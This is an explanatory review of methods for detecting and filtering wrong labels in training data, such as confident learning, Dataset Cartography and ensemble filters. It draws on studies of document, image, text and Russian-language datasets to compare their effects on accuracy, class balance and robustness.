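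The models' predictions support this. On the 1,166 test pages that the review moved to another category, LayoutLMv3 predicted the old, wrong label 75.8% of the time and the corrected one 15.7% of the time. A much simpler classifier based on word frequencies predicted the old label on 56.8% of them.

The mechanism is easy to see in scans that contain only a notice that the image is not available online. Most of these scans are labelled "advertisement". The test set has 54 of these notices, and all 45 classifiers that the auditors trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for every one. The disagreement rule would therefore flag the 11 notices with other labels and keep the 43 labelled "advertisement", although all 54 labels are wrong.

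The models also used identification codes to reproduce labels that the pages themselves did not support. These codes were stamped on most pages during the litigation and reveal roughly where in the archive a page came from. When the researchers erased the codes from the test pages, the image models' agreement with the original labels fell by 12 to 18 percentage points on pages that fit no category, fit several or remained uncertain, but by only 2 to 4 points on the other pages.

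Near-duplicates are another possible explanation, but probably not the main one. About 35% of the test pages have a near-duplicate in the training set, so their probabilities are not truly out-of-sample. Among the pages that the review moved to another category, 48% have a near-duplicate, compared with 21% of the other wrong or unsure pages, yet confident learning found errors in both groups about equally often.

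A more direct test is to use a model that never trained on these labels. The audit gave Jev, a commercial model that picks one option from a list, the page image and the 16 category names. Jev agreed with the original label on 72.1% of all test pages and on 79.0% of the correctly labelled ones, which implies that it disagreed with about 80% of the wrong or unsure labels. The same calculation for LayoutLMv3 gives 23%. Jev also rejected 21% of the correct labels, so only about a third of the labels it disagreed with were wrong. Used alone as a filter, it would discard many correctly labelled pages. But it caught about 80% of the errors while flagging 28% of the pages, which is strong evidence that much of the other models' difficulty in finding wrong labels came from what they had learned from those labels.

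### Correct labels that score low

The audit also lets us work out which correct labels a filter would drop. The last column below is calculated from the other three and is approximate. All figures are averages over the eleven models.

| Category | Labels wrong or unsure | Pages flagged | Wrong labels found | Correct labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 30.7% | 5.6% | 12% | 3% |
| Scientific report | 13.2% | 10.3% | 24% | 8% |
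| Presentation | 6.3% | 9.0% | 40% | 7% |
| Email | 11.1% | 0.8% | 5% | 0.3% |

The filter was nearly 30 times as likely to remove a correctly labelled scientific report as a correctly labelled email. The 16 categories are equally large, so rarity cannot explain the difference. A more plausible reason is that "scientific report" covers charts, test results, research proposals and drafts of papers, some of which look like pages from other categories, while printed emails mostly look alike. The filter would also remove a larger share of scientific reports than of letters, even though letters are mislabelled more than twice as often.

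Within a class, a filter can wrongly flag examples written in a particular style. Northcutt and colleagues used a simple text classifier to look for wrong star ratings in Amazon reviews. Most of the twenty most suspicious ratings did look wrong, but those of the sarcastic reviews did not. One reviewer gave a single star and wrote "Just what the world needs, more generic r&b." The classifier predicted five stars because it averaged the meanings of the words and ignored tone.

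Shevchenko and Bruches (2026) found in *Data Filtering Methods for Training Language Models* that rare classes are also at risk. They fine-tuned the same language model, rubert-base-cased, on each of three collections of Russian texts. The first filter they tested was confident learning, with four-fold cross-validation. The second, Dataset Cartography, averages the probability the model assigns to each example's given label over ten epochs of training, then drops the examples whose average is below a cutoff found from the shape of the sorted scores.

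| Collection | Training texts | Flagged by confident learning | Flagged by Dataset Cartography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in forum posts | 49,123 | 3.8% | 9.3% |
| RuCoLA: is the sentence acceptable Russian? | 8,524 | 18.4% | 14.5% |
| TERRa: does one sentence follow from another? | 2,337 | 35.5% | 11.0% |

In RuCoLA, "unacceptable" is the smaller class, but it accounts for 1,289 of the 1,567 labels that confident learning flagged (82%) and for 94% of those that Dataset Cartography flagged. Shevchenko and Bruches suggest that annotators are less certain about unacceptable sentences. The model may also have been worse at recognising the rarer class. Confident learning sets a separate threshold for each class to offset such a bias, but this may not have been enough.

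Nobody checked the flagged texts by hand, so the precision and recall of both filters are unknown. The very high figure for TERRa is therefore weak evidence of how many of its labels are wrong. The unfiltered model's macro-averaged F1 on TERRa was only 0.64, which in a two-class task suggests that it got roughly a third of new examples wrong. It could have flagged about that many labels even if most of those labels were correct. On the forum posts, where the model reached 0.94, confident learning flagged far fewer. Posts labelled as sarcasm received the most flags there, 535 of 1,841.

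One way to tell difficulty from label noise is to add label errors deliberately. When Brodley and Friedl did this with their bush-fire data, the filters' probability of discarding a correct label stayed almost constant as the error rate rose. The filters were discarding fire days because the classes were hard to predict, regardless of the quality of the labels.

### Checking flagged examples before dropping them

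Human review of the flagged examples keeps the sarcastic reviews and unusual scientific reports from being removed, because a person can see that their labels are right. Reviewers who checked the 4,719 RVL-CDIP test pages with the lowest scores would find errors on 35 to 40% of them, about three times the rate on randomly chosen pages. The model's predictions can also serve as suggested corrections, since they matched the correct category in 67 to 89% of cases where a flagged page had one. But reviewers would still miss the errors that the filter doesn't flag, which were the majority in this case.

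Reviewers also make mistakes. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* assumes that every detected error gets its correct label, but acknowledges that relabelling in practice may leave errors in place or add new ones. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) recommends collecting several labels for examples unlike most others in the training set, instead of dropping the examples. It says that cleaning methods have a real chance of failing on such examples and that losing them harms the final model.

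Language models can do some of the reviewing, though the evidence so far is modest. *Adjudicator* (You and Paul, 2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that is now old, on 1,000 product listings from an online shop, half of them in the wrong category. A single model had a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.38. Three copies of the model with different instructions, voting together, had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.45. Precision would be lower in ordinary use, because only about 15% of the labels in the full data set are wrong. If the models made mistakes at the same rates there, precision would be about 0.26 for the single model and 0.50 for the three voting together.

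The full Adjudicator system scored an F1 of 0.99, but this does not measure how well it detects wrong labels, because one of its three voters uses the true category. That voter receives the distance between the recorded and true categories in the shop's catalogue, and any distance above zero counts as strong evidence of an error. Someone cleaning a real data set does not have the true category, so they could not compute that distance.

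## What filtering does to the accuracy and robustness of the trained model

Finding wrong labels is useful only if training on the remaining data produces a better model. The usual measure is test accuracy, the share of new examples that the model classifies correctly. Another is robustness to label noise, or how little test accuracy falls as the share of wrong training labels rises. In 2014, Smith and Martinez gave 40% of the training examples random labels. Accuracy fell from roughly 82% to 61% for a multilayer perceptron and from roughly 78% to 65% for RIPPER, which learns a list of rules. RIPPER was more robust, because it lost about 13 points instead of 21, but the perceptron is the better choice when nearly all the labels are correct.

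"Robust" also has other meanings. A model may be robust to shifted data, such as photographs from a different camera, or to adversarial inputs, which someone has altered slightly to cause a mistake. It may also be robust across subgroups if it works about equally well for every kind of example. A model that is robust in one of these senses may not be robust in the others.

### Filtering data without added errors

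In 2013 Smith and Martinez tested filters on 54 data sets with nine learning algorithms. Most earlier researchers had added artificial errors to their data, but Smith and Martinez relied on the errors already there. They compared a single-algorithm filter, which uses the same algorithm for filtering and for the final model, with an ensemble filter that uses all nine. The table gives average test accuracy in percent.

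| Final model | No filter | Single-algorithm filter | Ensemble filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 81.74 | 81.72 | 83.40 |
| Decision tree | 80.80 | 80.75 | 81.61 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 79.91 | 79.53 | 80.85 |
| Locally weighted learning | 72.80 | 70.91 | 73.48 |
| Naive Bayes | 76.94 | 75.88 | 78.92 |
| Nearest neighbour with generalisation | 80.14 | 80.34 | 82.21 |
| Random forest | 82.28 | 82.14 | 82.93 |
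| Ridor (rules) | 79.90 | 79.02 | 80.57 |
| RIPPER (rules) | 79.76 | 79.87 | 81.26 |

The single-algorithm filters did not significantly raise accuracy for any of the nine algorithms, and significantly lowered it for four. The ensemble filter significantly raised accuracy for all nine, by 0.7 to 2.1 points. The adaptive filter did no better than the plain ensemble filter.

The ensemble filter's reported gains are probably somewhat too high, because Smith and Martinez reported the highest accuracy from three cut-offs (50, 70 and 90% of the classifiers) for each data set. Choosing the highest produces a gain even when the cut-offs are equally good. If the three measured accuracies varied independently by chance, with a standard deviation of one point, the highest would average 0.85 points above the true value. The actual overestimate may be smaller because the three cut-offs were tested on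 the same examples.

### Voting instead of filtering

The nine classifiers in the ensemble filter can also vote on each new example. Trained on unfiltered data, this voting ensemble reached 84.37% accuracy, significantly more than any of the nine algorithms reached on filtered data, even though the cut-off used for filtering was a favourable one. Voting also takes less computation to train because it needs no additional final model. However, each prediction requires running all nine classifiers instead of a single model trained on filtered data.

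Filtering came closer to the voting ensemble's accuracy on data sets with many suspected errors. In nine of the 54 data sets, classifiers almost unanimously misclassified more than 10% of the examples. On these nine, the voting ensemble averaged 67.7% accuracy, while the filtered algorithms ranged from 62.6 to 68.2%. None of the differences was significant, but nine data sets are too few to detect a small difference. Smith and Martinez also looked for a rule to predict when filtering helps, using measures such as the overlap between classes, but found none that worked well.

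Filtering the voting ensemble's own training data lowered its accuracy from 84.37% to 83.62% when the best cut-off was chosen for each data set. With the same cut-off for every data set, accuracy was 83.40% at a cut-off of 50%, 82.21% at 70% and 73.96% at 90%. Choosing the cut-off separately added only about 0.2 percentage points to the best of these.

The 73.96% figure is hard to believe, because the 90% rule drops the fewest examples and its result should be the closest to the unfiltered 84.37%. If that column contains a mistake, the 83.62% figure may also be too low, because a correct 90% result would probably have been the best choice on some data sets.

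### Adding wrong labels to the training data

In 2014, Smith and Martinez tested the effect of more frequent errors by changing the labels of 0 to 40% of the training examples at random and leaving the test examples alone. They trained the final models with five of the nine algorithms on 54 data sets, some of which differed from those used before. The filter used cross-validation and a fixed cut-off of 50%. The weighting method weighted each example by the share of classifiers that agreed with its label.

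The first three accuracy columns below are averages over the five algorithms, calculated from the published results. The last column gives the accuracy of a voting ensemble in which each member first drops the training examples it misclassifies.

| Labels changed | No filter | Filter | Weighting | Voting, no filter | Voting, filtered members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0 | 80.3 | 79.6 | 83.4 | 83.0 |
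| 10% | 77.4 | 79.0 | 78.5 | 82.1 | 81.7 |
| 20% | 73.6 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 79.9 | 79.9 |
| 30% | 68.9 | 74.4 | 74.7 | 77.1 | 77.7 |
| 40% | 62.4 | 69.7 | 70.1 | 72.0 | 73.3 |

Without added errors, the filter's average gain was only 0.3 points and was not significant for any of the five algorithms. The fixed cut-off may explain the difference from the 2013 study. So may cross-validation, which had also reduced the benefit of filtering in that study. In their other 2014 paper, which reports the same filtered accuracies without added noise, Smith and Martinez acknowledge that they chose the fixed cut-off because it gave the highest accuracy on the test set.

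With 10% or more of the labels changed, filtering significantly improved the accuracy of all five algorithms. It also made them more robust, as average accuracy fell by 17.6 points between 0 and 40% noise without the filter and by 10.6 points with it. The multilayer perceptron and the random forest benefited most. They were the most accurate of the five on the original data but the least accurate at 40% noise, where the filter raised the perceptron's accuracy from 60.8 to 69.4% and the random forest's from 59.8 to 70.1%.

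Other filters did less well. When the random forest filtered its own training data at 40% noise, its accuracy was only 62.8%. Three older filters significantly lowered the accuracy of all five algorithms when the data had no added errors. One of them, Zeng and Martinez's 2003 neural-network filter, cut the perceptron's accuracy from 81.7% to 69.2%. Even with 40% of the labels changed, the perceptron was slightly less accurate with that filter than without it.

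The voting ensemble was significantly more accurate than every filtered algorithm at every noise level. But its accuracy fell by 11.3 points between 0 and 40% noise, slightly more than the average fall for the filtered algorithms, so it was no more robust by the definition above. It stayed ahead because it was more accurate to begin with.

Several earlier studies found that filtering beats voting once 10% or more of the labels are wrong. Differences in the number and variety of voters may explain why the results disagree. The accuracy of an ensemble of three classifiers fell from 82.6% without added noise to 64.9% with 40% noise, below all five filtered algorithms. The ensemble of all nine classifiers still reached 72.0% at that noise level.

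Filtering the members' data made the voting ensemble significantly worse at 0% and 10% noise and significantly better at 30% and 40%. This agrees with the 2013 finding that filtering harms a voting ensemble when errors are rare, and it does not depend on the doubtful 90% column. However, each member filtered its own data here, whereas in 2013 all the members shared one filtered training set.

These results are close to a best case because they all come from uniform noise, the kind for which the given-label probability ranks labels correctly.

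### When weighting works better than dropping

The best treatment for suspicious examples depends on the learning algorithm. In their paper on weighting, Smith and Martinez compared weighting with filtering for five algorithms at five noise levels. Weighting was significantly better in six of the 25 comparisons and filtering in seven, with no significant difference in the other 12.

Without added errors, weighting was better for the multilayer perceptron and filtering was better for the other four algorithms. Weighting raised the perceptron's accuracy from 81.67% to 82.26%, the only significant gain from any method in that paper on the original data. Smith and Martinez attribute the difference to how the algorithms learn. Every training example can move a perceptron's class boundary, and a badly misclassified one produces a large error signal, so reducing its weight limits its effect on the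 boundary. In a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour classifier, an example affects only a small region.

At high noise levels, weighting overtook filtering for three other algorithms, with significantly better results for the random forest and the nearest-neighbour classifier at 30 and 40% noise, and for the decision tree at 40%. This is probably because the nine classifiers make more mistakes when they learn from such noisy data, so a filter discards many correct examples, while weighting keeps some of their influence. Weighting also needs no threshold, which is useful in practice because people can't choose a threshold by its accuracy on test data they don't yet have.

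### Image classifiers

Large neural networks can gain much more from filtering, because without it they memorise many of the wrong labels. *Confident Learning: Estimating Uncertainty in Dataset Labels* reports results for ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on CIFAR-10 with class-conditional label errors spread over all pairs of classes. The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over ten trials.

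| Labels wrong | No filter | Drop all disagreements | Confident joint | Prune by noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 78.4 | 89.6 | 91.1 | 90.7 |
| 40% | 60.2 | 83.9 | 86.7 | 87.1 |
| 70% | 27.0 | 31.5 | 32.4 | 41.0 |

When the share of wrong labels rose from 20% to 40%, the network trained without filtering lost 18.2 percentage points of accuracy, while the network trained after filtering with the confident joint lost 4.4. Most of the gain from filtering came from dropping every example whose predicted class differed from its label. The per-class thresholds of confident learning added 1.5 points at 20% noise and 2.8 points at 40%. The best of seven competing methods, which also selects examples by cross-validation but repeats the process several times, reached 87.8% accuracy at 20% noise and 84.4% at 40%.

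At 70% noise, filtering with the confident joint raised accuracy by only about 5 points, and pruning by noise rate raised it by about 14. The network still misclassified most of the test images. With so many errors, a wrong label can be more common in a class than the right one, which violates a condition of the method's theory.

The gains were much smaller on ImageNet. The same researchers removed between 20 and 100% of the images that confident learning had flagged and trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, from scratch each time. Accuracy improved moderately, even after they had removed about a tenth of the training set, and was nearly always higher than after removing the same number of random images. The validation images used to measure accuracy also have label errors. If annotators labelled sidewinders as "horned vipers" in both the training and validation sets, a model that learned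 the difference would be marked wrong for correct answers. Measured accuracy can therefore underestimate the benefit of removing training errors that also occur in the validation labels.

Li and colleagues retrained networks after removing the examples flagged by the label-swap audit, which uses gradients instead of predicted probabilities. They kept the original run's training settings and random seed. As a control, they also retrained after removing the same number of randomly chosen examples. These are some of their results with the ViT-S network, in percent.

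| Training labels | Removed | Original accuracy | After removing flagged examples | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority label | 5.2 | 94.6 | 96.3 | 94.7 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst label | 29.8 | 72.1 | 89.1 | 73.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% symmetric noise | 19.3 | 90.6 | 98.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 60% symmetric noise | 56.4 | 48.1 | 94.7 | 49.9 |
| CIFAR-100N | 20.6 | 68.9 | 75.7 | 68.9 |
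| Food-101N | 14.2 | 80.3 | 82.2 | 79.9 |

Filtering raised accuracy in all 22 combinations of data, noise and network, by 11.5 points on average and by up to 47. Removing examples at random changed accuracy by less than 2 points in either direction, so the gain came from the choice of examples to remove. When all the labels were clean, the audit removed at most 1.2% of the data, and accuracy changed by at most 0.13 points.

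The settings with artificial noise raise the average gain considerably. The gain averaged 20 points in the ten settings with symmetric noise but only 4.5 points in the 12 with labels from people or the web. Two of those 12 use the deliberately bad "worst" labels, and the average gain in the other ten was about 2.5 points.

The original networks also trained well past their peak test accuracy, so they had fitted nearly all the wrong labels. Stopping earlier would have narrowed the gap. The measured benefit of filtering is therefore larger than it would be against the best network that someone could have trained on the same data.

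Confident learning, which filters by probabilities, did as well as the audit in this test. Over 11 settings with ViT-S, average accuracy was 77.3% without filtering, 90.2% with the audit and 90.3% with confident learning. Dropping the same number of examples as the audit had flagged, but choosing those with the highest loss under the final model, gave 85.8%. Confident learning found more of the wrong labels than the audit but also removed more correct ones, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

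### Text classifiers

Confident learning also improved a simple classifier that predicts whether an Amazon review gave one, three or five stars. Filtering a training set of a million reviews raised test accuracy from 83.9 to 86.4% after five passes through the data and from 84.4 to 90.1% after 50. The classifier trained on unfiltered reviews got worse between 20 and 50 passes, while the one trained on filtered reviews continued to improve.

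This experiment favours the filter. The original reviews contained too few errors for a clear test, so the researchers built a training set that included all 244,000 reviews their own methods had flagged, and an estimated 24% of its labels were wrong. This added many examples of the kind that confident learning finds, but it did not make the errors that confident learning misses, such as those that follow a pattern, any more common.

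Shevchenko and Bruches used three collections of Russian texts as they were. The table shows macro-averaged F1, which weights all classes equally, regardless of their size. "Cartography" stands for Dataset Cartography, and each random column shows the score after randomly removing as many texts as the filter to its left removed.

| Collection | No filter | Confident learning | Random | Cartography | Random |
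|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in forum posts | 0.935 | 0.932 | 0.933 | 0.926 | 0.924 |
| RuCoLA | 0.664 | 0.626 | 0.610 | 0.644 | 0.630 |
| TERRa | 0.644 | 0.658 | 0.523 | 0.644 | 0.585 |

Filtering improved the score in only one of the six cases, confident learning on TERRa, and the evidence for that improvement is weak. The gain in F1 was 1.3 points, but the test set has about 290 texts, so an accuracy of around 65% would have a standard error of almost 3 points. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

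The filters look better when compared with random removal, which they outperformed in five of the six cases. On TERRa, removing 829 random texts lowered F1 by 12 points, whereas removing the 829 that confident learning chose did no measurable harm. Some of that gap may be chance, because results can vary considerably between runs when the training set is so small. Outperforming random removal is also a low standard, because the data could simply be left unfiltered, which gave better results than filtering on RuCoLA and the forum posts.

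### How filtering can make a model worse

Removing data does the most harm when the dataset is small. Random removal barely affected models trained on the forum posts, of which more than 44,000 remained, but it considerably harmed models trained on the much smaller TERRa collection. A filter has to remove enough wrong labels to make up for the correct examples it discards.

Filtering can also change the balance between classes. On RuCoLA, confident learning removed mostly texts from the smaller class, which may explain why macro-averaged F1 fell by almost 4 points. Reweighting can restore a class's share but not the variety of the examples that the filter removed.

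Accuracy alone can hide this problem. Smith and Martinez point to a data set on ozone levels where all nine filtered algorithms beat the voting ensemble, although it contains few suspected errors. Eight of the nine scored exactly 97.12%, and the ninth scored 97.13%. Such different algorithms are unlikely to agree so closely unless they make almost the same predictions. The filter had probably removed so many examples of the rare class that the algorithms learned to predict the common one every time. Such models would have high accuracy but never predict a high-ozone day. The same may have happened with a small data set of patients recovering from surgery, where all nine filtered algorithms scored 71.11%.

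Filtering thins out the examples near class boundaries because ambiguous examples get low scores even when their labels are correct. Suppose a classifier separates automobiles from trucks by size alone, on a scale from 0 to 10. Every vehicle below 4 is an automobile, every vehicle above 6 is a truck, and the two overlap in between. If a filter drops everything between 4 and 6, any boundary in that range fits the remaining data perfectly, so the data no longer determine where the boundary should go. The gap in Cheng and colleagues' distilled examples probably lowered accuracy on their image data in the same way.

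Filtering near the boundary between two classes can also make a model overconfident. Suppose a dataset contains 100 equally blurred pictures, 70 of automobiles and 30 of trucks, all correctly labelled. A filter that drops every example whose given label has a probability below 0.5 removes the 30 trucks and keeps the 70 automobiles. The final model then learns that such pictures always show automobiles, although the true probability is 0.70. Its accuracy on similar pictures stays the same, because "automobile" was already the best guess.

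Filtering may also reduce the benefit of voting in an ensemble, because voting helps only when the members make different mistakes. If three classifiers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 89.6% of the time, but if they always agree, it is right only 80% of the time. Smith and Martinez argue that classifiers differ mainly in how they treat noisy examples, so removing these examples makes the classifiers more alike. As evidence, they report that after filtering, an ensemble of three similar classifiers reached 82.09%, compared with 83.62% for all nine. The less varied ensemble was less accurate, but this comparison doesn't directly measure whether filtering reduced the variety.

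### Shifted data, subgroups, adversarial inputs and preference labels

The experiments above use test data much like the original training data, so they do not show whether filtering makes a model more or less robust to shifted data. Average accuracy on such test data is a poor guide to robustness. Suppose 1% of the pictures in a data set show vehicles from directly above, and a filter drops so many of them that the model's accuracy on such pictures falls from 60% to 30%. Overall accuracy then falls by only 0.3 points, which is easy to overlook. If the model later classifies drone photographs, 30% of which show vehicles from directly above, the same weakness lowers overall accuracy by 9 points.

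The vehicles seen from above are a subgroup, and the same arithmetic applies to groups of people. A filter that improves average accuracy can make a model worse for a small group whose examples look unusual to the scoring model. None of these studies reports accuracy for subgroups within a class before and after filtering. Harm to a rare class would show up in macro-averaged F1, but harm to an unusual group within a common class would not.

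The studies do not test adversarial inputs either. Filtering could plausibly help, because a network that memorises a wrong label gives a wrong answer for that picture and possibly for others very close to it. Ordinary test accuracy is not enough to tell whether it does, since an attacker searches for the rare inputs on which the model fails.

These studies also do not filter preference labels, which developers use to train language models and which record which of two model answers a person preferred. Two careful people can prefer different answers, so a label with a low probability of being correct may reflect a minority opinion instead of a mistake. Dropping such labels could make the model's predictions agree better with the majority while removing evidence that people disagree.
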